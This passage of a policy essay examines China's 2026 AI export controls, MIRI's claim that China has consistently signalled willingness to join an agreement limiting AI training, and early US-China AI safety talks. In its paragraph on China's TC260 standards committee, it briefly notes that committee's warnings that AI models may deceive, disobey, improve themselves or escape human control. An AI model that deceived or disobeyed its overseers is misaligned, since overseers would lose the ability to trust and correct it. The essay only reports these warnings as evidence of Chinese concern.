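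The draft does not make Xi's speech false. Most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and one stated purpose was to stop the misuse of systems that write malicious software by themselves. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also describes a proposed ban on exporting AI agents that serve China's national defence, which is unsurprising. But American officials defend their own controls in much the same terms, and three months earlier Xi had objected to stretching national security too far.

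China's situation had changed. In 2018 Xi worried about technology that foreigners could withhold from China, but by 2026 China also had technology it wanted to withhold from them. Analysts quoted by the Global Times made the same point, describing a country that had once relied on imported technology and now exported it as well.

Reuters gave a small example of the security dilemma in the same report. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, worried Beijing because it could strengthen cyberattacks, and Chinese companies were trying to develop their own versions.

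### Whether the statements amount to an offer

In the October 2026 version of its memo, MIRI repeated that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" on how the world should govern AI, and had begun to do so by 2017. MIRI has a stake in this claim, because its own plan makes little sense if China would never join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out that plan, under which Washington and Beijing would lead a group of countries in limiting the size of AI training runs and restricting dangerous research.

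The sentence is fair as a claim about willingness to talk, but MIRI supports the claim of consistency since 2017 poorly. Its only source for that date is the AIDP, which promised cooperation on laws and international rules but mostly told officials to compete. The next statements the memo quotes are from 2023. MIRI skipped the years in between, when Xi's letter and Fu Ying's speeches would have helped its case, though Xi's Politburo speech would not have.

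The memo also mixes speakers of very different rank. It groups Xi and the premier with Yi Zeng, an AI ethicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned that AI could cause human extinction and signed a call to pause large AI experiments. None of the official statements includes an offer to restrict the training of Chinese models.

MIRI wrote in its July version that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control". The quotation that followed was a milder call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". By October, MIRI had removed its introduction to the quotation but kept the quotation.

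The memo's best evidence comes from TC260, the less prominent committee that sets China's main standards for AI and cybersecurity. In September 2026 it wrote that AI was showing signs of improving itself and might develop faster than people could foresee or control. It also listed deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models. A standards committee writes for engineers and companies, so these warnings are hard to explain as statements meant only to influence Washington.

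Other researchers have recently been less hopeful about what China would accept. Qi expected neither country to make voluntary concessions on military AI. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, in the same collection, argued that American policy concentrates on ever more capable models, while China's puts more effort into spreading AI through the economy. If so, China might give up less than the United States by agreeing to limit the most powerful systems. But Chinese companies were also building very large models. During the conference at which Xi spoke, the start-up Moonshot released one with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and said it would be the largest open-source model in the world.

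Jinghan Zeng, writing on the PLA, described Beijing's repeated support for regulation as progress despite its inconsistency, and asked how far China's actions could match its words. China and the US have since taken some small steps that partly answer that question. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold regular talks about AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) noted that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by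 the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Even a sincere Chinese offer would need somebody able to carry it out. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, seven Chinese ministries and agencies, the PLA, and the country's new AI safety network all have an interest in AI risk, but none has clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. The American government has a similar gap, since its system for testing such models, which Trump began to set up by executive order in June 2026, is still voluntary and incomplete.
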